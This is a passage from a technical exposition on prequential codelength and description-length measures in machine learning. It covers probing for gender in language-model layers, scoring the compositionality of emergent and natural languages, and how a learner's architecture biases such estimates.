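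A short code shows that the labels are easy to read from the vectors, but a long one may only mean that this probe failed. This weakens an early use of the method, in which a long code was the goal. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, trained text classifiers to remove traces of gender, race or age from their internal vectors, using a second network that tried to predict the attribute as an adversary. They then measured the codelength of the attribute to check the result. The codelength rose considerably, but another kind of probe might still recover the attribute. The paper cites a case in which a newly trained classifier found information that the network used in training had missed.

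### Uses in 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use codelength as a ready-made score to answer other questions. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used it to measure how easily gender can be read from each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and similar text encoders, using 396,347 short biographies. In every model they report, gender was easiest to read from the final layer. Some methods for reducing gender bias made a model's outputs less biased while making gender easier to read from its vectors.

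Zakizadeh and Pilehvar compared each layer with the same layer of a randomly initialized model. In a layer close to the end, the random model allowed clearly better compression than the trained one. They interpret this as the trained model suppressing gender before bringing it back. Another possible explanation is that random weights pass on telltale words such as "she", which a trained layer blends with other information. Good compression alone does not show that training put the property there, so every layer needs a random baseline. Good compression also does not show that the model uses the property.

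*Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) compares languages with different sound inventories and different amounts of data, so for features of speech sounds it reports the uniform codelength divided by the prequential codelength, a ratio Voita and Titov also used. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar print the inverse of this ratio, although they interpret higher values as better compression. The ratio also depends on the number of labels, as with the repeated sentences in the toy language. For the raw string in the parity example, it is 2 with 2,000 labels and 10 with 10,000.

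The vectors can also come from outside a network. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, tested methods that highlight the input words behind a model's answer. In their main results, a probe received only the five highest word-importance scores from a supplied document and had to predict whether the model had answered from that document or from memory. In other tests, the probe had to predict which of two documents the model had used. The fewer bits the probe needs per answer, the more the highlights reveal about which source the model used.

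Sun and colleagues also estimated the mutual information between the scores and the model's behaviour. This estimate overfits easily, so they added the codelength, which showed similar trends. A method based on the attention head that most favoured the chosen answer did best overall. Two widely used methods, one based on gradients and the other on attention in the last layer, revealed little. When a single document contradicted what the model had memorised, these two methods left about 91% of the uncertainty about the model's behaviour, as measured by mutual information.

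*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* extends the question from small probes to the fine-tuning of whole language models. A model that has a hidden skill and one that lacks it can start with the same accuracy, just as probes for a real property and a control task can end with the same accuracy. Excess description length (EDL) is meant to tell the two models apart. This matters for safety because someone with few examples and little computing power may be able to bring out a hidden skill. However, a model may use its first examples to learn the expected answer format, which adds bits early in training that are unrelated to the skill.

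## Scoring compositionality by the codelength of the semantics function

Elmoznino and colleagues score compositionality using the number of bits it takes to describe the semantics function, f. This function maps a sentence made of discrete symbols to the vector or object it stands for, in the opposite direction to a probe, which maps vectors to discrete labels. The group first proposed the score in 2024 and published it in *Towards a Formal Theory of Representational Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2025), in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

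The usual principle of compositionality places no limit on f, so even the random mapping in the toy language satisfies it. Each word can mean itself, and f can be the table that lists the object for each pair of words.

The principle also classes a language as either compositional or not, although compositionality seems to be a matter of degree. The meaning of most English sentences follows from their words, but the meaning of idioms doesn't, and many words change meaning slightly with context. A codelength in bits can reflect these differences.

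### A program in four parts

Suppose we record the activity of one layer of an image classifier for N photographs. This gives a representation Z, a table of N vectors with D numbers each. Nobody has supplied any sentences. Elmoznino and colleagues assume that the shortest program for Z writes a short sentence for each vector and then translates the sentences into vectors. The length of the program has four parts:

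- K(p_w), the bits for a language, which is a probability distribution p_w over sentences,
- K(W|p_w), the bits for the sentences W, encoded at −log₂ p_w(w) bits each,
- K(f), the bits for the semantics function,
- K(Z|W, f), the bits that correct the errors of f.

The complexity of the representation is then

K(Z) = min { K(p_w) + K(W|p_w) + K(f) + K(Z|W, f) },

where the minimum is over all choices of p_w, W and f together. The sentences aren't in English or any other human language. They use whatever symbols make the program shortest. For photographs, a sentence might list the objects in the scene and how they relate to one another.

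A sentence can rarely determine a vector exactly, so f gives a mean and a standard deviation for each number in the vector. The program corrects the prediction with a code based on the normal distribution, which uses more bits the further the true number lies from the mean. Elmoznino and colleagues compare these corrections to the part of a thought that a person can't put into words.

If the shortest program for Z has some other form, the four-part total can be far larger than K(Z). The reason for using the four-part form despite this risk is to find out whether a representation has the symbolic structure that some cognitive scientists attribute to human thought.

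### The score

The compositionality of the representation is

C(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W).

The denominator is the sum of the last two parts of the program, the semantics function and the corrections. Both also appear in the numerator, so the score equals 1 plus the ratio of the bits for the language and its sentences to the bits for turning those sentences into vectors. A high score means that the sentences carry a lot of information and that a short function can translate them accurately.

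The ratio gives a low score to a representation that is the same for every photograph, because K(Z) is small. K(f) alone would give it the best score, since one word and a function that returns a constant can describe it, even though it carries no information about the photographs. The ratio also gives a low score to an arbitrary mapping, because f has to be a large table, and to a representation that varies smoothly, because discrete words can only approximate it and the corrections take many bits.

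People or trained agents often supply the sentences themselves. A language system is a fixed set of sentences W^L paired with the representations they stand for, and its score is

C^L(Z) = K(Z) / K(Z|W^L).

The program now receives the sentences as input, and they do not count toward its length. K(Z|W^L) is therefore the conditional complexity K(y|x) from before, with sentences as inputs and representations as outputs. It can exceed K(Z) by at most a small constant, because a program can ignore its input, so the lowest possible score is about 1. The sentences provide a share 1 − 1/C^L(Z) of the information in Z, which is zero at a score of 1, half at 2 and seven eighths at 8.

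### How fast a lookup table grows

A vocabulary of V words allows V^M sentences of M words, and a lookup table for an arbitrary mapping needs an entry for each. If every word contributes its own part of the vector, f needs only V entries and a fixed rule for combining the parts. If a word's contribution also depends on its position, as in the toy language, f needs M × V entries, which is still proportional to V.

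Many mappings lie between these extremes, because some words have to be read together. The next table uses a vocabulary of 10 words, sentences of 16 words and vectors of 64 numbers. The semantics function divides each sentence into groups of words, looks up each group and joins the results.

| Words per group | Entries | Numbers per entry | Numbers in the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 40 |
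| 2 | 100 | 8 | 800 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 16 | 160,000 |
| 8 | 100 million | 32 | 3.2 billion |
| 16 | 10¹⁶ | 64 | 6.4 × 10¹⁷ |

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) makes a similar comparison for mappings that pair every sentence with a different object. Such a mapping orders V^M objects, and by the counting argument most orderings have no description much shorter than a list. Adding a third word to the sentences of the toy language, again with eight choices, raises the codelength of an arbitrary mapping from about 296 bits to log₂(512!), or about 3,875 bits. The codelength of a word-by-word mapping rises only from about 31 bits to 46.

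A program for N recorded vectors never needs a table of more than N entries, however many sentences are possible. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) accordingly estimates the complexity of a random encoding of a dataset as roughly the length of a list that gives a message for every item. If Z holds 1,000 vectors of 64 numbers each, it has 64,000 numbers in total, so the 160,000-number table in the third row is longer than Z itself.

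### Tests on representations with known programs

Elmoznino and colleagues first tested the definition on representations they had generated with their own programs, so they could calculate all four terms. In most tests, they drew 1,000 random sentences and used lookup tables like those above, with the same default sizes. In others, they parsed the sentences with a small grammar in which each rule combined the vectors of its parts differently.

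They compared C(Z) with topological similarity, an older score. To calculate it, you measure the distance between every pair of sentences and between their vectors, then correlate the two sets of distances.

| What they increased | C(Z) | Topological similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Rises | Falls |
| Vocabulary size | Rises sharply, then falls | Falls |
| Numbers per vector | Falls | Rises |
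| Words per group | Falls | Falls |
| Number of grammar rules | Falls | Varies, with only a loose trend |

The formulas explain most of these results. Longer sentences carry more bits, and if the vectors stay the same size, each word accounts for fewer of their numbers. As the vocabulary grows, the bits per sentence grow only with the logarithm of its size, but the table grows in proportion to its size, so the score peaks and then declines. Longer vectors enlarge the table without adding bits to the sentences.

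These tests check whether the definition agrees with intuition, but they don't test prequential coding, because nobody trained a network to estimate the terms. The complexities are the lengths of the programs that generated the data, although for large tables a shorter program exists, as we have seen. This probably doesn't affect the trends. A random 16-word sentence takes about 53 bits, much less than a vector of 64 numbers at any reasonable precision, so the score is close to 1 with either program.

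### Where prequential coding enters

For a language system, prequential coding estimates the denominator, K(Z|W^L). Alice and Bob both have the sentences, and Alice sends the representations in blocks, as before. The prequential codelength L_preq(Z|W^L) includes both K(f) and K(Z|W^L, f).

In the earlier examples, it was difficult to separate a mapping's complexity from the errors it leaves, because this meant subtracting one upper bound from another. The ratio avoids the subtraction by putting both terms in the denominator, so a complex function that makes no errors can get the same score as a simple one that makes many.

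In the toy language with 64 sentences, K(Z) is 384 bits if we treat the objects as independent random draws. The prequential codelength was 48 bits for the word-by-word mapping and 384 bits for the random mapping with the plain lookup learner. The scores are therefore 384/48 = 8 and 384/384 = 1.

These scores depend on what the list of data looks like:

- If each object occurs exactly once, in random order, K(Z) is only about 296 bits. The best codes described earlier then give nearly 10 for the word-by-word mapping and 1 for the random one.
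- If the objects come in a systematic order, such as all the red ones first, a short program can print them without using the sentences. K(Z) is then tiny, and the ratio reveals nothing about the language.
- If every sentence occurs 50 times, in random order, K(Z) rises to about 19,200 bits, but the codelengths stay at 48 and 384. The scores become 400 and 50, although neither mapping has changed.

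A score of 1 therefore indicates an arbitrary mapping only if sentences don't repeat. We can still compare two languages on the same list, since the word-by-word mapping scores eight times as high with or without the repeats.

The score of 8 also leaves out K(learner), the length of the learner's own description. This term cancels when we subtract two codelengths from the same learner, but not when we divide. If the learner took 1,000 bits to describe, the full bound on K(Z|W^L) for the word-by-word mapping would be 1,048 bits, and the score would be 384/1,048, well below 1. The score of 8 therefore measures how well the sentences compress the objects for someone who already has the learner.

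### The direction of the error

If we know K(Z), the error can only go one way. Apart from K(learner) and the usual constant, the prequential codelength is never shorter than K(Z|W^L). An overestimated denominator makes the ratio too small, so

K(Z) / L_preq(Z|W^L) ≤ C^L(Z).

The estimate is a lower bound on the score, so a high value shows that the sentences make the representations easy to describe, but a low value may only mean that the learner missed the pattern. The lookup learner would also give the word-by-word language a score of 1.

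If the objects were drawn uniformly at random, we know K(Z) to a good approximation, because almost no such list can be compressed much. For the activity of a neural network, we don't know K(Z) and have to estimate it with another code. The score is then a ratio of two upper bounds, which can be higher or lower than the true score. Suppose the true complexities are 300 and 100 bits, so the true score is 3. Codelengths of 450 and 110 bits would give 4.1, while codelengths of 330 and 165 bits would give 2.

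The estimate can even fall below the lowest possible score. For the random mapping with each object used once, dividing the 296 bits of K(Z) by the plain lookup learner's 384 gives 0.77, because the learner wastes bits by assigning probability to objects that have already appeared. We can detect this error because the score is impossible, but we could not tell from the score alone that an estimate of 2 was wrong if the true score were 3.

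When two languages describe the same representations, K(Z) is the same for both, so the ratio of their scores depends only on the two denominators. This removes one source of error from the comparison, but the ranking can still be wrong if the learner suits one language better than the other.

### Representations made of real numbers

A real number can have infinitely many digits, so no finite program can print it exactly. Before calculating K(Z) for a vector, we have to round its numbers to multiples of some step ε. A number z with probability density p(z) then takes about

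−log₂ (p(z) × ε) = −log₂ p(z) + log₂(1/ε)

bits. Halving the step adds one bit for every number. If the sentences don't predict these finer digits, the extra bits appear in both the numerator and the denominator and push the score towards 1.

Suppose Z has 1,000 vectors of 100 numbers. The language and its sentences take 100,000 bits, the semantics function takes 20,000, and the corrections take 3 bits per number, or 300,000 bits. The score is 420,000/320,000, or 1.31. If we make the quantization step 1,024 times smaller, the corrections take 13 bits per number and the score falls to 1,420,000/1,320,000, or 1.08, even though the structure of the representation hasn't changed. Multiplying every number in Z by 1,024 and keeping the old step would have the same effect, so the score also depends on the units.

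If f predicts every vector exactly, greater precision adds no corrections. It still lengthens the entries in f, which also lowers the score, but f usually has far fewer entries than Z has numbers. For their generated representations, Elmoznino and colleagues fixed the precision at 0.01 and used the Skellam distribution, a discrete approximation to the normal distribution.

Training software usually reports −log₂ p(z), or its equivalent in natural logarithms, without the log₂(1/ε) term. A density can exceed 1, so this loss can be negative, and a ratio of two such losses is meaningless. The difference K(Z) − K(Z|W^L) is safer, because log₂(1/ε) cancels if both terms use the same step ε.

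If Z is fixed and the step is already finer than the prediction errors, the choice of step hardly affects which of two languages has the shorter codelength, but it does change the relative difference between their codelengths. For example, codelengths of 320,000 and 400,000 bits differ by 25%. A finer step that adds ten bits to each of the 100,000 numbers raises them to 1,320,000 and 1,400,000 bits, which differ by only 6%.

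### Finding the sentences

If we aren't given the sentences, we have to find the ones that make the program shortest before we can calculate C(Z). There are exponentially many sets of sentences to consider. Elmoznino and colleagues outline how a discrete autoencoder could search for good ones, but they leave building it to future work.

The autoencoder would have three networks. An encoder e turns each vector into a sentence, a second network gives the probability p_w of that sentence, and a decoder f predicts the vector from it. Training minimizes

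Σ [−log₂ p_w(e(z)) − log₂ p(z; f(e(z)))],

where the sum is over all the vectors in Z and p(z; f(e(z))) is the probability of the true vector under the decoder's prediction. This loss covers the sentences and the corrections. It leaves out K(p_w) and K(f), so Elmoznino and colleagues would either rely on the tendency of trained networks to be simple or add penalties that encourage simplicity.

We would apply prequential coding after this search. With the sentences fixed, we could train fresh copies of the language model and the decoder on growing amounts of data. The language model's codelength would estimate K(p_w) + K(W|p_w), and the decoder's would estimate K(f) + K(Z|W, f). Both terms of the ratio would then be estimates, and the lower bound from the previous example, where K(Z) was known, would no longer hold.

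Training such an autoencoder is difficult because gradients can't pass through the choice of a discrete word. The most common method, the VQ-VAE, approximates the gradients, but its training is often unstable and can collapse to a degenerate code. Elmoznino and colleagues also suggest starting with weighted mixtures of words and gradually hardening them into single words. Another option is a GFlowNet, a network that learns to sample sentences with probability proportional to a reward. GFlowNets avoid approximate gradients but are hard to train if very few sentences have a high reward.

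Even a perfect search might not give a unique score. In the example with 420,000 bits, the program could write the 300,000 bits of corrections as extra words at the end of the sentences. The semantics function would then need a routine of perhaps 1,000 bits to decode them. The total length would hardly change, but the denominator would fall from 320,000 to 21,000 bits and the score would rise from 1.31 to about 20. The definition uses the shorter program, even if the difference is one bit, so the choice of programming language could determine which score results. Limiting the length of sentences would rule out the second program, but the score would then depend on the limit. Language systems avoid this problem because their sentences are fixed in advance.

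### The definition of October 2026

Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, use a different definition, without the ratio, the sentences or the semantics function. Elmoznino and Lajoie, in *Defining and quantifying compositional structure*, had presented a new approach of this kind in a blog post. The new definition applies to any object x that one can cut into parts, such as a string, an image or a dataset. It uses the shortest two-part description of the object, which consists of a model m_x and the remaining details. For an object with parts a and b, the novel compositional structure is

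C(a, b → x) = K(m_x | m_a, m_b).

This is the number of bits needed to describe the model of the whole to someone who has the models of the parts.

The paper explains the idea with computer programs, where the model is a library of reusable functions. Suppose two pieces of code each contain the same long block once. Turning the block into a function doesn't shorten either piece alone, but it shortens the combined program, so the combined library contains a new function. If the second piece only uses functions from the first piece's library, joining them adds no new functions. The same is true if the two pieces are unrelated, because the combined library contains only the functions already in their separate libraries.

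One can repeat the comparison at every level, for instance by cutting a string into halves, quarters and so on. The results form a profile that shows the scale at which new structure appears. The profile depends on where one cuts. The paper conjectures that the natural way to divide an object is the one that gives the largest total.

The new quantity can't simply replace the old score for language systems, and can even reverse its ranking. An example is the toy language with every sentence repeated 50 times, where the two parts are the list of sentences and the list of objects. You can't tell from either list alone which sentence goes with which object, so the semantics function is new structure in the whole. Encoding this function takes about 296 bits for the random mapping and 31 for the word-by-word mapping. The new measure is therefore higher for the random mapping, whereas C^L(Z) is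 higher for the word-by-word one.

Elmoznino and colleagues tested the definition by searching for objects that score highly. They evolved strings of 128 symbols to have novel structure at several scales, and compared them with strings evolved only for a complex model. Across ten runs, the strings evolved for novel structure had more deeply nested repeats, even though their grammars were shorter. In three runs with small images, evolving for novel structure gave more unified pictures, while evolving for a complex model often gave unrelated bands of colour.

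The 2026 experiments do not use a true prequential code. For strings, the model is a grammar, a set of rules that replace repeated stretches with names, and the researchers count the bits needed to write the rules. For images, they train a small network to predict a pixel's colour from its position. They estimate the information in the network from the area between its training loss and the final network's loss, a method they base on Blier and Ollivier's work. To compare a whole image with its quarters, they adjust the quarters' networks to match the network for the whole, then add the area under that learning curve to any remaining mismatch.

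This estimate uses the training loss on pixels that the network sees again at every step, whereas a prequential code counts each label once, before the learner trains on it. The estimate can therefore exceed the size of the uncompressed data. The smallest image patches have 32 training pixels with three colour values each, and these 96 values take 192 bits uncompressed. If the loss averaged 0.1 bits per value above its final level for 250 steps, the estimate would be 96 × 250 × 0.1 = 2,400 bits. Elmoznino and colleagues describe it as a low-compute stand-in for comparing images, and say that their estimates aren't formal bounds in either direction.

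## Results on emergent and natural languages

Elmoznino and colleagues used their score for language systems in two experiments before they turned to the newer definition. In both, the sentences are fixed in advance, so computing the score requires only K(Z) and K(Z|W^L). The first compares languages that artificial agents invented under two kinds of training. The second compares translations of the same image captions.

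### Languages invented by agents

The agents play a reference game in which a speaker network takes an object as input and sends a short sentence to a listener network, which tries to identify the object among several candidates. Both earn a reward when the listener is right. The words have no preset meanings, so the agents have to settle on shared meanings by trial and error.

The game has the same dimensions as the toy language with 64 sentences. Each object has two attributes with eight possible values each, and each sentence has two words from a vocabulary of eight. The agents can therefore give every object its own sentence only by using all 64. They could assign one word to each attribute or pair sentences with objects arbitrarily. The agents win every time with either solution, so the reward alone does not favour the compositional one.

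In iterated learning, each generation has to learn its language from what the previous one happened to say. Simon Kirby and other researchers of language evolution proposed that this pressure makes languages compositional. Yi Ren and colleagues built it into the training of agents in 2020, and Elmoznino and colleagues used their code. After the agents have played the game for a while, the speaker describes objects for a new generation of agents that start from random weights. The new agents train on these descriptions for a limited time, play the game themselves and then pass their own language on. A mapping that a new network learns quickly is more likely to be passed on than one it has to memorize entry by entry.

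Prequential coding also gives shorter codelengths to mappings that a fresh network learns quickly, so we would expect iterated learning to shorten the codelength. *A Comunication Framework for Compositional Generation* (2025) cites theoretical support for this, a finding that compositional mappings have the smallest upper bound on Kolmogorov complexity among one-to-one mappings.

To measure the languages, Elmoznino and colleagues had each trained speaker produce 50 sentences for every object, which gave 3,200 pairs. The learner was a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It turned each word into 64 numbers and predicted the two attributes separately. They set aside 400 pairs for early stopping, which left 2,800 for Alice to send in 56 blocks of 50, and they retrained the network after each block.

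Languages that emerged without iterated learning scored 1, the lowest possible value. Those that emerged with it scored higher and also had higher topological similarity.

### Checking the numerator

The stated value of K(Z) makes these scores hard to interpret. Elmoznino and colleagues number the objects from 1 to 64 and count log₂ 64 = 6 bits for each, which gives K(Z) = 64 × 6 = 384 bits. But the learner predicts an object for each of 2,800 pairs, and encoding all of those objects at 6 bits each takes 16,800 bits. The numerator and denominator therefore describe lists of different lengths.

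The first block alone takes about 300 of the 384 bits, because the network has nothing to train on yet and each of the 50 objects takes about 6 bits. Even if the network then predicted every other object with certainty, the score would be 384/300, or 1.28. To score 1, it would have to encode the other 2,750 objects in 84 bits, or about 0.03 bits each. It would therefore have to give the right object a probability of about 98% on average, starting immediately after its first 50 examples.

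The next table shows what four kinds of language would score with each numerator, assuming that the pairs arrive in random order and that an ideal learner for each language retrains after every 50 pairs.

| Language | Codelength (bits) | Score with K(Z) = 384 | Score with K(Z) = 16,800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word by word, one sentence per object | 300 | 1.28 | 56 |
| Arbitrary, one sentence per object | 550 | 0.70 | 31 |
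| Word by word, but every sentence covers two objects | 3,050 | 0.13 | 5.5 |
| Sentences chosen at random each time | 16,800 | 0.02 | 1 |

For the arbitrary language, the first block contains only about 35 of the 64 sentences. A sentence that first appears in a later block adds 6 bits each time it occurs in that block, because the learner can't store it until the block ends. For the language in the third row, the learner soon stores both objects that a sentence can stand for, but it still needs one bit each time to tell them apart.

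The arbitrary one-to-one language does not score 1 with either numerator. With a numerator of 16,800 bits, a score of 1 would mean that the sentences carry no information about the objects, or that the network learned nothing from 2,800 examples. With a numerator of 384 bits, it would mean that the network learned the language nearly as fast as an ideal learner learns a word-by-word language, which would be surprising for agents that had no iterated learning.

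A third possibility is that the calculation replaces any score below 1 with 1. This would be legitimate, because the true score can't fall much below 1. The arbitrary language would then score 1 with the 384-bit numerator, but a perfect language could still reach only 1.28.

The paper gives no rule for matching the two totals. Elmoznino and colleagues have made their code public, and reading the lines that compute the ratio would settle the question. Any score above 1.28 would rule out the combination of a 384-bit numerator, an uncompressed first block and a codelength summed over all the pairs. Until someone resolves this, we can't use the absolute scores to determine how much of the information about the objects comes from the sentences.

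The ranking of the two groups is more reliable. K(Z) is the same for both, so the higher score with iterated learning must come from a shorter codelength, whichever numerator was used.

It is less clear whether the codelength was shorter because the agents used more regular languages or because they used less ambiguous ones. In the table, the regular language in which sentences cover two objects takes more than five times as many bits as the arbitrary language without ambiguity. The agents' languages could well be ambiguous, because the game has only 64 sentences for 64 objects. If the speaker sometimes uses a second sentence for one object, that sentence either already belongs to another object or leaves another object without its own sentence.

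Reporting the final loss next to the score would help to separate the two explanations, because the loss would be close to zero for the arbitrary language and one bit per object for the ambiguous one. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* (2026) measures the two properties separately. In its simulations, a pupil learns a language from a tutor, and three scores measure how many different signals the pupil uses, how consistently parts of a signal match parts of a meaning, and how closely the pupil's language matches the tutor's. In one condition, all three quickly reach their maximum, which reproduces earlier results. The scores use entropies and direct comparisons, so they don't depend on the codelength of a trained network.

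### Why topological similarity agreed

Topological similarity doesn't depend on K(Z) or a learner, so the problem with the numerator can't affect it. Its agreement is therefore some independent evidence that iterated learning made the languages more regular.

The measure suits a game this small. Suppose we count how many words differ between two sentences and how many attributes differ between their objects. In a word-by-word language the two counts are always equal, so the correlation between them is 1. If we pair sentences and objects at random, the correlation is zero on average.

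But topological similarity measures only one kind of regularity. For example, colours, shapes and words could be numbered from 0 to 7, with the second word giving the shape and the first giving the sum of the colour and shape numbers, going back to 0 after 7. Every object still has its own sentence, and a program can recover the colour with one subtraction. The mapping is therefore only slightly more complex than a word-by-word one, yet its topological similarity is 0.36 instead of 1.

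An ideal code would exploit the subtraction, but an ordinary network might not learn it, because networks often need many examples to learn arithmetic that wraps around and here there are only 64 different sentences. The codelength under such a network could also be long, so both measures might make this simple language look complex. The measures agree on the agents' languages, but both could have failed to detect a rule like this one.

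*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues that emergent languages are often compositional but vary in how they express the same meaning, which hides their structure from many existing measures. Suppose a language with a larger vocabulary has two words for red. Two sentences that differ only in which word they use can describe the same object, so the distance between the sentences is one while the distance between the objects is zero. This lowers topological similarity. For a learner that stores words, the extra word adds only one dictionary entry, or 3 bits in the toy language. Synonyms should therefore affect codelength less than topological similarity, as long as they don't create ambiguity.

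*Information Structure in Mappings* also finds that regularity correlates strongly with generalization early in training, but that the correlation disappears once a language is regular enough to generalize reliably. Two languages could therefore differ in codelength and still let the agents describe new objects equally well. The reference game experiment can't test this because Elmoznino and colleagues trained the agents on all 64 objects.

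### Image captions in four languages

Natural languages have no list of objects to serve as meanings, so Elmoznino and colleagues used sentence embeddings instead. These are vectors that a trained network produces so that sentences with similar meanings get vectors that are close together.

The researchers used 414,010 English captions from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, because they expected captions to have common words and simple grammar. A translation model with 3.3 billion parameters translated the captions into French, Spanish, German and Japanese. The researchers judged a sample of the French, German and Japanese translations to be of high quality, but they did not check the Spanish ones because none of them spoke Spanish. A multilingual embedding model with 278 million parameters computed a vector for each translated sentence.

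The comparison excludes the English originals because the embedding model had probably been trained on far more English than any other language, which could have given English an advantage unrelated to its structure. The results therefore cover four languages, all represented by machine-translated text.

The learner had the same architecture as the embedding model. It kept that model's pretrained word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words or pieces of words, because 400,000 captions are too few to learn a large vocabulary. All the later layers started from scratch. The learner was first retrained after 1,000 sentences, then each time the number of sentences had grown by about half. Early stopping used 10,000 held-out sentences.

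The codelengths for the four languages were nearly equal. Elmoznino and colleagues did not estimate K(Z), but assumed it was about the same for every language because linguists commonly hold that languages are equally expressive. The score is then an unknown constant divided by the codelength, so the experiment gives only relative scores. A language with a codelength 5% longer than another's would score about 5% lower, but we could not tell whether the two scores were near 1 or near 10.

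Topological similarity gave different results and separated the languages more clearly, but this doesn't show that it found a real difference in compositionality. Its value depends on how one measures the distance between sentences, which is harder for natural sentences than for two-word ones. "A man is riding a horse" and "someone on horseback" mean nearly the same thing but share hardly any words. Languages also differ in how they divide meaning into words. German often joins two nouns into one word where French uses three, and written Japanese has no spaces, so someone has to decide where its words end.

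### Whether the models created the similarity

We would expect near-equal codelengths if the four languages are equally compositional, but also if the translator and the embedding model had removed most of the differences between them.

All four sets of sentences come from the same English captions, which is a bigger concern than the translator. The sets therefore describe the same things in the same amount of detail, and a translation may follow the English wording more closely than a native speaker would. Even the original captions contain few idioms, so the data leave out one of the main ways natural languages depart from compositionality.

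The embedding model is a more serious problem. It uses a 2020 method by Nils Reimers and Iryna Gurevych, which trains a multilingual model to give a translated sentence the same vector as its English original. The vectors for the four languages should therefore be similar, which makes it more reasonable to assume that K(Z) is equal. But the same network, with the same weights, computes the vectors in every language, and that network is a program for Z given the sentences. At 32 bits per parameter, it gives K(Z|W^L) the same upper bound of about 8.9 billion bits for all four languages, however different their grammars are. One language could still need a much shorter program than another, but the shared network makes large differences less likely.

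The pretrained word embeddings narrow the comparison further. In the toy language, all 48 bits of the word-by-word code went towards learning what the words mean. If Bob had received those meanings at the start, he would only have had to learn the rule for combining them. Elmoznino and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they estimated the complexity of the sentence vectors given the word embeddings, not given the words. The embedding model also learned to align the languages, so the French and Japanese words for "dog" may have similar vectors before the learner starts. The measured codelength then mostly reflects how the network combines word meanings that the embeddings already supply.

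Elmoznino and colleagues raise a different concern, that the two models may have trained on unequal amounts of text in the four languages. Poorer translations or embeddings would be more likely to create differences than to hide them, so the close codelengths are mildly reassuring on this point, although two errors could have cancelled out. This result doesn't rule out the possibility that the shared models made the languages look alike.

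Unequal embeddings could also undermine the assumption that K(Z) is constant. Suppose the embedding model gave every sentence in one language the same vector. Alice could send those vectors in very few bits, and dividing the constant by this tiny codelength would make the language look extremely compositional. Its true score would be close to the minimum, because K(Z) would be tiny as well. A less extreme failure would also inflate the score, so a short codelength could mean that the vectors contain less information about the sentences. Estimating K(Z) for each language, with a code that doesn't use the sentences, would reveal this.

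Rounding the vectors more finely shrinks the relative difference between two codelengths, so it is also hard to judge how close "nearly equal" is. The difference in bits is easier to interpret, especially when compared with the variation between training runs with different random seeds.

A control language would test whether this setup can detect differences in structure. One could shuffle the words within each French caption and keep the vectors of the original captions. If the shuffled captions gave nearly the same codelength as real French, the similarity of the four languages would be little evidence about grammar. Captions that native speakers wrote for the same photographs would remove the translator's influence, and vectors from separately trained models would test the effect of the shared embedding model. However, separate models would make the assumption of equal K(Z) harder to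 defend.

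## Bias from the model class and from prior knowledge

The learner in the caption experiment started with word embeddings from another network, and the codelength left out the bits in them. Prior knowledge of this kind can make a codelength too short, while a learner that misses a pattern makes it too long. We can separate the two errors by writing the codelength as

L_preq(y|x) = K(y|x) − I + S,

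where

- I = K(y|x) − K(y|x, learner) is the number of bits saved by already having the learner,
- S = L_preq(y|x) − K(y|x, learner) is the slack, the number of bits the learner wastes.

K(y|x, learner) is the length of the shortest program that outputs y when given the inputs x and the learner. Apart from small constants, neither I nor S can be negative, and I can't exceed K(learner), while S has no upper limit. A learner that starts from random weights has a short description, so I is small and the codelength can't fall far below K(y|x).

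### Simple mappings with long codes

For any learner, we can build a simple mapping whose labels take at least as many bits to encode prequentially as under the uniform code. We go through the inputs in order, train the learner on the labels so far, and give the next input the label with the lowest probability under the current model. With c possible labels, that probability is at most 1/c, so each label takes at least log₂ c bits.

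A program can produce the list of labels from the learner and a short loop, so K(y|x) is at most K(learner) plus a constant. For a two-kilobyte training script, this bound is about 16,000 bits, not counting software libraries. The codelength for a million yes-or-no labels is at least a million bits. Each further label adds at least one bit to the codelength and nothing to the program, so the gap grows without limit.

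A pseudorandom mapping is hard for every practical learner, whereas that list is hard for one particular learner. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to a million, and a program encrypts each number with a secret 128-bit key and uses the first bit of the result as the label. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* notes that the JAX software library generates its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on in this way. The program needs only the cipher and the key, so K(y|x) is at most a few tens of thousands of bits, however many labels there are.

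Cryptographers believe that no fast algorithm can guess the next bit of a good generator noticeably better than chance, although nobody has proved that such generators exist. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the key length. On this assumption, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that the fast program with the shortest total description of n such bits still needs more than n − 2 − nε bits to encode them, averaged over all keys, where ε is a tiny bound on how well a fast algorithm can distinguish the output from random bits. Training a network is fast in this sense, so we expect a codelength close to a million bits for the million labels, or more if the network becomes overconfident.

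A slow learner that contained the cipher could do far better by giving all 2¹²⁸ keys equal probability and ruling out keys as labels arrive. The true key starts with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so the total code length can't exceed 128 bits. But the learner would have to test about 3 × 10³⁸ keys, which no computer can do.

Real networks show a similar effect on cellular automata. In the experiment described earlier, language models made no progress in predicting a row of cells after 48 steps of rule 30. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* also tested eight steps of the same rule. A Transformer reached the lowest possible loss when it predicted the final row from the first, but its loss stayed above the minimum in the reverse direction. A program for the reverse direction need not be much longer than one for the forward direction, because it can try every first row. Neither the direction nor the number of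 steps changes the complexity of the mapping much, but both affect whether a network can learn it.

A prequential codelength therefore measures how easily a particular learner picks up a mapping, which can be hard even if the mapping is simple.

### Rankings that depend on the architecture

Changing the learner can also reverse which of two mappings is estimated to be more complex. An example is the word-by-word mapping and the sum mapping from the discussion of topological similarity, both in the toy language with 64 sentences. In the sum mapping, the second word gives the shape and the first gives the sum of the colour and shape numbers. The programs for the two mappings differ by one subtraction.

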